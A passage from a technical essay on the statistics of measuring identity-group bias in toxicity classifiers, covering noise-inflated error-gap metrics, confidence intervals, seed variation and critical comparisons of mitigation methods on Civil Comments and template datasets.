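When every group had the same true rate, the ordinary intervals never contained the true variance of zero. According to the formula, two rounds of sampling noise add about 0.0063 to the variance in the equal-sized groups, so the uncorrected results centre on that value instead of zero.

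Lum and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. They trained a classifier on the Adult Income dataset, census records of 48,842 Americans, to predict who earned more than $50,000, and it was 87.3% accurate. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of the true-positive rate excluded zero for both race and age, which suggests a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so these data don't establish whether the classifier treats the groups equally.

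A bootstrap interval for the FPED has the same flaw. The sum is positive in practically every resample, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of bias. A tester can instead simulate a classifier with the same FPR for every term, using the actual number of comments for each, and check whether the measured FPED is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

### Sentences from the same template

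All the calculations so far assume that errors on different comments are independent. Template sentences violate this assumption in two ways, with opposite effects on the gaps.

A classifier that flags "Being deaf is fun" will probably flag "Being deaf is great" too, so 50 fillings of one pattern carry much less information than 50 unrelated sentences. A standard formula multiplies the variance of a rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sentences per pattern and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If m is 50 and ρ is 0.2, the variance is 10.8 times as large, and 757 sentences give only as much precision as about 70 independent ones. If such errors affect one term at a time, the FPED expected from noise rises from 0.43 to 1.4.

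A template pattern may be hard to classify whichever identity term fills it. Such a pattern raises the error rates for all terms together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the gaps are less noisy than a calculation that assumes independent errors would imply.

Resampling whole templates, as Wang and Song did, accounts for both effects. They also used it to estimate intervals for changes measured on the same templates. For example, Hy4's excess FNR for immigrants rose after they added HateCheck's definition, and the interval for that rise was 1.8 to 6.1 points. Because both measurements used identical sentences, differences in difficulty between templates largely cancelled out.

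Their intervals may still be slightly too narrow. Some HateCheck templates are misspelled versions of others, and Hy4's errors on such pairs had a correlation of 0.55. Resampling by template treats the two as separate evidence, so resampling each original together with its misspelled versions would be safer.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the clustered standard error for related questions. If a classifier gets either all or none of the sentences in each cluster right, each cluster counts as a single observation. If the errors are unrelated, the formula gives the ordinary standard error. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the bell curve when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that these intervals also fail for clustered questions. No resampling scheme can make up for a test having very few patterns, such as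 the five that Seshadri and colleagues reworded.

### Intervals for individual terms

Reporting each term's rate with its own interval avoids the upward bias, because a single rate involves no absolute value. The toolbox *meval* (2025) uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small groups than adding and subtracting two standard errors. With 4 false positives among 13 tweets, the Wilson interval runs from 13% to 58%. With no false positives among 25, it runs from 0% to 13%, whereas the two-standard-error method gives a zero-width interval.

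Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose how to test for a disparity based on group size. They compare how often a classifier gives a certain decision inside and outside a group. If there are at least 30 cases of each decision on both sides, they use an ordinary significance test. Otherwise, they update a flat prior with the observed counts and draw many plausible rates for each side from the resulting distributions. They then report a disparity if the middle 95% of the differences between those rates excludes zero. They develop the method for demographic parity but show that it extends to error rates.

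Their method also shows when a group has too few comments to test. If a classifier flags 30% of all comments and only ten are about a group, at least six of those ten must be flagged to show that comments about the group are flagged more often. If 90% of all comments pass, it takes at least 35 comments about a group, all of them passing, to show that they pass more often.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points over 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, retraining the model each time. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged unfairness in about half the splits and the test flagged it in none. For a large group in the Adult data, the test detected a disparity that the fixed limit missed. A statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter, so the test can't replace a judgment about size. With 50 terms, about two or three of the 95% intervals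 will exclude equality by chance.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) combines such intervals into a single number, the "significant excess", by averaging a contribution from each group. A group's contribution is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A measured gap of 20 points with an interval from 5 to 35 contributes 5, while the same gap with an interval from −2 to 42 contributes nothing.

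In the example with 50 equal terms and 100 comments each, this rule would cut the sum expected from noise from 1.2 to about 0.03. But it would also usually count a true gap of 5 points as zero, because the interval extends about 6 points or more to each side. A classifier can therefore get a perfect score because its test set is small, so a tester should publish group sizes alongside the score. Dropping small groups can also hide true gaps, and Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise people whom the data already under-represent.

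### When only some comments carry group labels

Labelling a large dataset by group is expensive, so testers often label only part of it. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, derives an interval for the gap from such a sample. Each labelled comment provides a rough estimate of the gap on its own: its error (0 or 1) divided by its group's share of the data, with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. The average of these estimates is the measured gap δ. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray, then gives the number of comments needed to exclude zero with confidence ρ:

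n > [2σ² + 2δ/(3γ)] · ln(2/(1 − ρ)) / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the individual estimates and γ a lower bound on the smaller group's share.

Ethayarajh calculates that detecting a gap of 5 points with 95% confidence requires 11,903 examples if the two groups are equal in size. That is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Ethayarajh therefore concludes that most such datasets can reveal only the most egregious bias.

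The figure assumes the largest possible variance, which in effect means a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong. With error rates around 10%, the same formula gives about 1,300. The number rises again for rare groups. If 5% of the harmless comments are about a group, detecting a 5-point gap in FPR takes about 7,200 labelled harmless comments, roughly 360 of them about the group.

The bound is also conservative. In a trial on a dataset of sentence pairs that used text genres in place of social groups, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with 100 examples. But the method requires a random sample, and the identity-labelled part of Civil Comments is not a random sample.

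### Training the same model again

A larger test set narrows all these intervals, but they describe one trained model. Retraining it with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples among other things, can produce different gaps. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Your fairness may vary* for toxicity classifiers built on 14 language models. They used the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rate between comments that mention a topic, such as religion, and comments that don't. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts, versions of the large DeBERTa model that differed only in seed had gaps from 0.11 to 0.30, while their balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. On the much larger Civil Comments data, the gaps varied by up to 0.05.

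A developer who trained one version and checked only its accuracy could thus have ended up with one of the fairest or one of the least fair models in the comparison. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes similar variation among 25 copies of the language model BERT trained from scratch. This variation led the researchers who trained the copies to question the value of common mitigation techniques.

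In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) separated test-set sampling noise from variation between training seeds in speech recognition. They trained a system with six seeds. Its word error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. In a test on accents, they enlarged the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

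They propose a rule for comparing two systems trained once each: the difference should exceed 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. The factor is 1.96 · √2 because both systems vary. If the FPED had a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, two single runs would have to differ by more than 0.83. With ten runs of each model, as in the 2018 experiment, the averages would have to differ by more than 0.26. Ginjala and colleagues caution that a standard deviation estimated from six runs is very rough.

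Variation between seeds moves each term's FPR up or down at random, so it inflates every run's FPED just as sampling noise does. Averaging the FPEDs of ten runs keeps this inflation and estimates how uneven a typical trained model is. Averaging each term's FPR over the runs before adding up the gaps removes most of the inflation and shows which terms consistently have worse error rates under the training method. A site that uses one model needs that model's own gaps, because they affect its users even if another seed would not have produced them.

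Published intervals often leave out the variation that comes from learning a method's settings. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of methods for correcting a vendor's early-warning system, states that its bootstrap intervals hold each method's learned settings fixed. The intervals therefore cover only the uncertainty from the test data, which was already considerable for a group of 42 people.

A model can give different results on different hardware or at lower numerical precision, even without retraining. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested this on predictions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Running a 24-billion-parameter language model in a compressed 8-bit format cut its equalized-odds gap between men and women on the employment task from 0.0515 to 0.0394, so it went from failing to passing a limit of 0.05. Changing only the arithmetic,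 and not the stored model, altered no verdict in their main tests. Whenever a verdict changed at the original thresholds, the limit lay inside the sampling interval, so the verdict was already uncertain.

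## Comparing mitigation methods with these metrics

A mitigation method can lower the FPED by reducing errors for the groups that suffer most of them, or by adding errors for everyone else. Take a classifier with an FPR of 0.30 for "gay", 0.06 for "Muslim" and 0.02 for both "deaf" and "Canadian", and apply two invented methods to it. The last row assumes 1,000 harmless comments for each term:

| | Before | Method A | Method B |
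|---|---|---|---|
| FPR for "gay" | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| FPR for "Muslim" | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| FPR for "deaf" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| FPR for "Canadian" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| FPED | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 400 | 160 | 1,200 |

Judged by the FPED alone, method B is the best, with a score of 0. But it triples the number of wrong flags, and it flags harmless comments about gay people no less often than before.

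A classifier that flags every comment has an FPED and an FNED of 0, so using both metrics doesn't prevent a useless classifier from scoring best. Average equality gaps are likewise 0 for a classifier that gives every comment the same score. But that classifier's BPSN and BNSP AUCs are only 0.5, so it can't score well on those metrics.

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) trained three language models to detect toxic comments and tried several mitigation methods on each. One method, SentDebias, removes the parts of a model's internal representation that encode an attribute such as religion. When they applied it to their finished RoBERTa classifier, the gaps between religious groups in false-positive rate, true-positive rate and AUC fell to 0, from 0.022, 0.16 and 0.027 respectively. But the classifier's overall AUC also fell, from 0.851 to 0.523, which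 is barely better than guessing.

SentDebias shrank all three gaps in five of the nine combinations of three models and three attributes. Another method also did so in five, while keeping every model's AUC above 0.80. Elsafoury and colleagues advise against SentDebias because it ruins performance, but the two methods look equal when compared only on the gaps.

### The levelling-down objection

Method B is open to the levelling-down objection, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) attributes to Derek Parfit, among others. The objection is that reducing inequality is not desirable if it requires making the better-off group worse off to match the rest. The extra flags on harmless comments about deaf people and Canadians do nothing for gay people, yet they improve the FPED.

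The objection applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. A method that gave all four terms an FPR of 0.10 would also bring the FPED to 0. The total would stay at 400 wrong flags, but 200 fewer would fall on comments about gay people and 200 more on the other comments. This is redistribution, and the question is whether one group's gain justifies the others' loss. Even method B may benefit the targets of abuse, because if it raises the FPR by lowering the threshold, the classifier also catches more abuse. The FPED doesn't measure this benefit, so a tester needs each term's FNR to know whether method B made everyone worse off.

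Defenders of equal error rates can also reply that a gap matters because it means a site treats some groups worse than others. On this view, a site that flags harmless comments about gay people five times as often as those about Muslims must justify the difference to gay people. Method B removes that complaint because the classifier no longer singles out any group. But the site also has a duty not to delete harmless comments, and it violates that duty more often with method B than with the original classifier. The reply therefore supports equality only as one requirement among several.

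*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* prevents levelling down by combining equality with a minimum level for each group. A tester could apply this to comments by requiring that no term's FPR rise above its value before mitigation. Method A passes this test, but method B fails it for three of the four terms. However, the rule would also reject a method that cut the FPR for "gay" from 0.30 to 0.05 and raised the FPR for "Canadian" from 0.02 to 0.03. A common ceiling, such as an FPR of at most 0.10 for every term, would allow that method and still exclude method B.

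### Comparisons that favour one method

When error rates are compared at a fixed threshold, a method can look effective without reducing bias. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. Toxic comments average 0.6, harmless comments about gay people 0.3 and other harmless comments 0.2. At a threshold of 0.4, the FPR is 16% for harmless comments about gay people and 2% for the others. A mitigation method that only subtracted 0.1 from every score would have the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.5. It would shrink the gap from 14 points to 2 and raise the FNR from 2% to 16%, without changing the ranking of the comments.

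A fair comparison therefore sets every model's threshold by the same rule, using ordinary comments outside the test set. Giving every model the same threshold is not enough, and letting each developer pick a favourable one is worse. The shared rule might be that each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, or that each catches 80% of toxic ones. If a site's moderators can review 500 comments a day, the natural rule is that each model flags 500 a day.

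For one of their mitigation methods, Elsafoury and colleagues added toxic examples to the training data until about half the comments about each group were toxic. The resulting models flagged more comments overall. With ALBERT, one of the three language models, the FPR gap between religious groups rose from 0.01 to 0.03. Part of that increase may come from the larger number of flags, and comparing the models at matched thresholds would have shown how much.

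Language models that answer only "toxic" or "not toxic" make matching harder. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), reports that models trained to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, tend to miss abuse, while chat models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, tend to flag too much. Comparing the FPRs of the two kinds would partly measure how readily each flags text in general. A tester can ask such models for a score and set a threshold on it. If only labels are available, one model is clearly better for a group only when at least one of its error rates for that group is lower and the other is no higher.

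A method also has an advantage if its training data contain the terms and sentence patterns used in the test. In Elsafoury and colleagues' experiment, the most successful method was to train the models on comments with identity words swapped so that every group appeared in the same contexts. All three gaps shrank in seven of nine cases, and the AUCs stayed between 0.837 and 0.873. But the team had built the test set with the same swapping procedure and groups. The models had learned to treat "Muslim", "Christian" and "Jewish" alike in such comments, which doesn't show how they would treat "Sikh". The 2018 mitigation experiment had a similar weakness, since one list of terms determined both the added passages and the test.

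Their additional check, which also used swapped comments, averages the changes in score and then takes the absolute value, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A model that adds 0.3 to the scores of half the swapped comments and subtracts 0.3 from the other half gets a perfect 0. The counterfactual gap used by Garg and colleagues avoids this by taking the absolute value of each change before averaging.

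A developer can report only the type of error that a method targets. If a method lowers the scores of texts that mention a group, the FPED or the BPSN AUC reflects the decrease in false positives but not the increase in false negatives.

### Reweighting and group-robust training on Civil Comments

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured both the benefit and the cost. The experiment used 200,000 Civil Comments: 160,000 for training, 20,000 for tuning and 20,000 for testing. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small version of the language model BERT, in three ways:

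- Ordinary training minimises the average error over all comments, so the most common kinds of comment dominate.
- Reweighting sorts comments by the identity they mention and by whether they are toxic. The smaller a comment's group, the larger its weight, up to a cap of 50.
- Group-robust training, known as Group DRO, adjusts the weights as it goes, raising them fastest for the groups on which the model is doing worst.

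The measures disagree about which model is best for comments that mention white people:

| Comments mentioning white people | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Total-error gap at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| Calibration error | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
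| Harmless comments scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Reweighting raised the BPSN AUC from 0.780 to 0.884 but lowered the BNSP AUC from 0.948 to 0.830, which suggests fewer false positives but more missed abuse. The average of the two AUCs barely changed, from 0.864 to 0.857, and Surana found no change in the subgroup AUCs. Reweighting thus seems to have shifted the scores of comments about white people without making the model better at separating the toxic ones from the harmless ones.

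Reweighting overcorrected the scores of comments about Christians. After ordinary training, the BPSN AUC was 0.912 and the BNSP AUC was 0.951. After reweighting, they were 0.972 and 0.831, so a slight tendency to score these comments too high had become a stronger tendency to score them too low. Judged by the BPSN AUC alone, reweighting would look successful for all eight groups tested.

Surana could not measure the BNSP AUC reliably for Black, Muslim, Jewish and gay people, because the test set had fewer than 50 toxic comments about each. The BPSN AUC for gay people rose from 0.801 to 0.917, but the experiment doesn't show how much more abuse of gay people the reweighted model would miss.

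The total-error gap is the difference in error rate between comments that mention a group and comments that mention no identity, counting both false positives and false negatives. The gap widened from 0.199 to 0.217 for white people, which is equivalent to about five of the group's 276 comments, and narrowed from 0.165 to 0.126 for gay people. The three models also distribute their scores very differently, so a common threshold of 0.5 doesn't match their operating points.

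Reweighting moved the scores of most harmless comments about white people towards 0 but pushed a few close to 1. The comment "His skin is white like the Clintons", which raters had labelled harmless, went from 0.91 to 0.99. The share of harmless comments about white people scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, which fits an increase from one comment to 19 out of 183. A site that deletes everything above 0.9 could therefore make more mistakes with the reweighted model, despite its better BPSN AUC. However, this comparison also doesn't match the models on how many toxic comments they catch, and the ordinary model may put fewer of those above 0.9 as well.

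### Calibration gaps

To measure calibration error, Surana sorts comments into 15 score ranges and compares the average score in each range with the share of comments that are truly toxic:

calibration error = Σᵦ (nᵦ/n) · |average score in b − toxic share in b|,

where nᵦ is the number of comments in range b and n the total. The calibration gap is a group's calibration error minus that of comments that mention no identity. Reweighting tripled the gap for white people, from 0.077 to 0.232. Some conflict between calibration and equal error rates was unavoidable because base rates differ, but the weights probably made it worse. They bring the total weight of toxic and harmless comments about a group closer together, whatever the true proportions, so the model has less reason to match the true frequencies.

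Group-robust training reduced the calibration gap to 0.017, with an interval that includes zero, but it did so by raising the calibration error for comments that mention no identity from 0.010 to 0.118. The error was also higher than after ordinary training for seven of the eight groups, and fell only for Jewish people, from 0.144 to 0.129.

Surana concludes that the ordinary model is significantly miscalibrated for every group, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Calibration error averages absolute differences, so small samples inflate it, as they do the FPED. Suppose 120 of 276 comments fall in the lowest score range and the remaining 156 are spread evenly over the other 14 ranges. A perfectly calibrated model would still have an expected calibration error of about 0.06, not far below the published 0.087 for white people. The bootstrap adds more noise, which may be why the measured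 gap of 0.077 is near the bottom of its interval, 0.064 to 0.144. But noise of this size can't explain the rise to 0.232.

Adjusting the models after training did little to close the gaps. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by a single factor, had no effect on any of the three models. Setting a separate threshold for each identity narrowed the ordinary model's total-error gap for white people by only 0.002 and widened its gap for Muslims from 0.093 to 0.112. Surana attributes this to harmless comments with extreme scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. Tuning a threshold on a few hundred comments could also produce such a result by chance.

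Surana also tested abstention, in which the classifier leaves its least certain cases undecided, for example so that a moderator can decide them. When the ordinary model left out 30% of comments, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The total-error gap for white people was still 0.114, because the model made many of the errors with high confidence. After group-robust training, leaving out uncertain comments raised the error rate.

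The experiment also used only one small model, and Surana reports no repeated training runs, so some differences may come from the random seed. The groups had only 83 to 566 test comments each. Surana writes that each comment counts only for the first identity it mentions, but the group sizes and the 18,217 comments without an identity add up to more than 20,000, so some comments probably counted more than once. Group-robust training also left 83% of the group weight on comments that mention no identity, so this was a weak test of that method. On HateXplain, the ordinary model's AUC was only 0.564, too low for a useful comparison between groups.

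Surana considers reweighting the more defensible choice in practice. That is reasonable for a site that sorts comments by score and worries most about false positives. For a site that treats scores as probabilities or wants to catch as much abuse as possible, these results favour ordinary training.

### When metrics pick different winners

An earlier experiment on Civil Comments also produced different winners. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) studied how best to combine a few good labels with many biased ones in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments and labelled another 878,620 with neural networks, whose labels exaggerate the biases in the human ones. They trained BERT-based classifiers in several ways, using five random seeds for each.

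Classifiers trained on all the data and then again on the human labels had the highest subgroup and BPSN AUCs, averaged over 13 identities. By the negative average equality gap, the least biased classifier was one trained without the biased labels, but the difference was tiny. For every method, a harmless comment that mentioned a group outscored a harmless comment that didn't between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, when 50% would be ideal.

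The two AUCs ranked the methods in the same order as overall AUC did. Nanda and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra training improved general accuracy rather than reducing bias. The average equality gap doesn't reward accuracy, but a classifier that assigns scores at random would get a perfect 0. A tester needs both kinds of measure, and should compare any rise in the BPSN AUC with the rise in overall AUC. If both go from 0.942 to 0.949, the method probably hasn't helped the group specifically.

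When Nanda and colleagues improved the networks that produced the biased labels, and so the quality of those labels, the advantage of the extra training over mixing all the labels fell from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points of AUC. They warn that their results may be specific to this setting.

Metrics can also give conflicting results for a single method. Elsafoury and colleagues' word-swapping method cut RoBERTa's AUC gap between racial groups from 0.021 to 0.003, but it raised the FPR gap from 0.003 to 0.018 and the gap in true-positive rate from 0.011 to 0.038. Their AUC gap compares AUCs computed within each group, so it misses score shifts between groups.

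### What recent papers on language models count as improvement

Some recent work on moderation by language models measures consistency between groups but not errors. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FairToT, which changes only the model's prompt. FairToT inserts the names of different groups into the same sentence and asks a language model how likely each version is to be implicitly hateful. If the answers vary too much, it prompts the model again to judge the sentences while ignoring which group they name.

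Their main measure is the variance of the scores across groups, averaged over sentences. With GPT-3.5 on a set of hateful tweets, it fell from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.00007 in most set-ups. But the second prompt instructs the model to keep all the scores within 0.02 of each other, and specifies offsets of −0.01, 0 and +0.01, in a repeating pattern, so that the scores are not identical. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, almost exactly the published result, so the drop mainly shows that the model followed the instruction.

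Ren and colleagues tested only hateful sentences and reported no accuracy or error rates. A model that scored every sentence 0.5 would have a variance of 0. In their example, mitigation changes a sentence's scores from 0.88 to 0.72 for Black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 for white people, and from 0.82 to 0.73 for immigrants. If the sentence is hateful and a site uses a threshold of 0.8, the original model flags two of the three versions and the mitigated model flags none. The method may still help in practice, but these measures can't show whether it does.

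Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, address a different problem: how to find the best of several models while they are already in use. One of their tests chooses among 56 language models that classify Civil Comments as toxic or harmless. Leaving aside the cost of running a model, they rate each one by

utility = accuracy − λ · gap,

where the gap is the difference between two racial groups in the share of comments flagged, and λ sets how much fairness counts. This gap corresponds to demographic parity, not equalized odds. It has a practical advantage, because a site can compute it at once without waiting for the true labels.

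When base rates differ, however, the formula can score a useless model above a perfect one. Suppose half the comments in a test set come from a group with a base rate of 28.4% and half from a group with 8%, two of the rates found in Civil Comments. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0.204, so with λ = 1 its utility is 0.796. A classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.818 and no gap, so its utility is 0.818. Kher and colleagues also include a setting that ignores accuracy, in which any model that gives every comment the same label gets the highest possible utility. They use this setting as an extreme test of their selection method, not as a recommendation. Their framework also accepts gaps in error rates, which would give the perfect classifier a utility of 1.

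Other papers from 2026 measure more types of error. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* reports the three AUCs separately, and Wang and Song report excess error rates in both directions.

### A procedure for reporting a comparison

A developer who wants to show that a mitigation method works could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, set aside some identity terms and sentence patterns, for example 10 of 50 terms and a third of the patterns. Report results separately for terms and patterns that the method has used and for those it hasn't. If the FPR falls from 0.30 to 0.06 for the first kind of term but stays at 0.25 for the second, the method has mostly taught the model a word list.
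2. Train several copies of the original model, the mitigated model and a control, with at least five random seeds each. The control should receive as much extra data or tuning as the mitigated model, but none aimed at the groups.
3. Set every model's threshold by the same rule on separate, ordinary comments. Repeat the comparison at two or three operating points that a site might use.
4. Publish the FPR and FNR for every term before and after mitigation, with the number of comments behind each rate. Name the terms that got worse. The FPED, FNED and AUCs can follow as summaries, alongside a measure of overall performance.
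5. Give an interval for each change, not only for each rate. On template sets, resample whole templates, and show the variation between training runs separately.
6. Repeat the test on real comments, comparing groups at similar levels of difficulty. If there are too few toxic comments about a group to estimate its FNR, say so instead of leaving the group out.

The developer should also decide in advance what counts as success, such as an FPR below 0.10 for every term and no rise of more than 2 points in any term's FNR. Suppose the FPR for "gay" then falls from 0.30 to 0.06 while its FNR rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The method misses the FNR target by one point. A site may still want to use it, because among comments containing "gay", it wrongly flags 240 fewer of every 1,000 harmless ones and misses 30 more of every 1,000 toxic ones.
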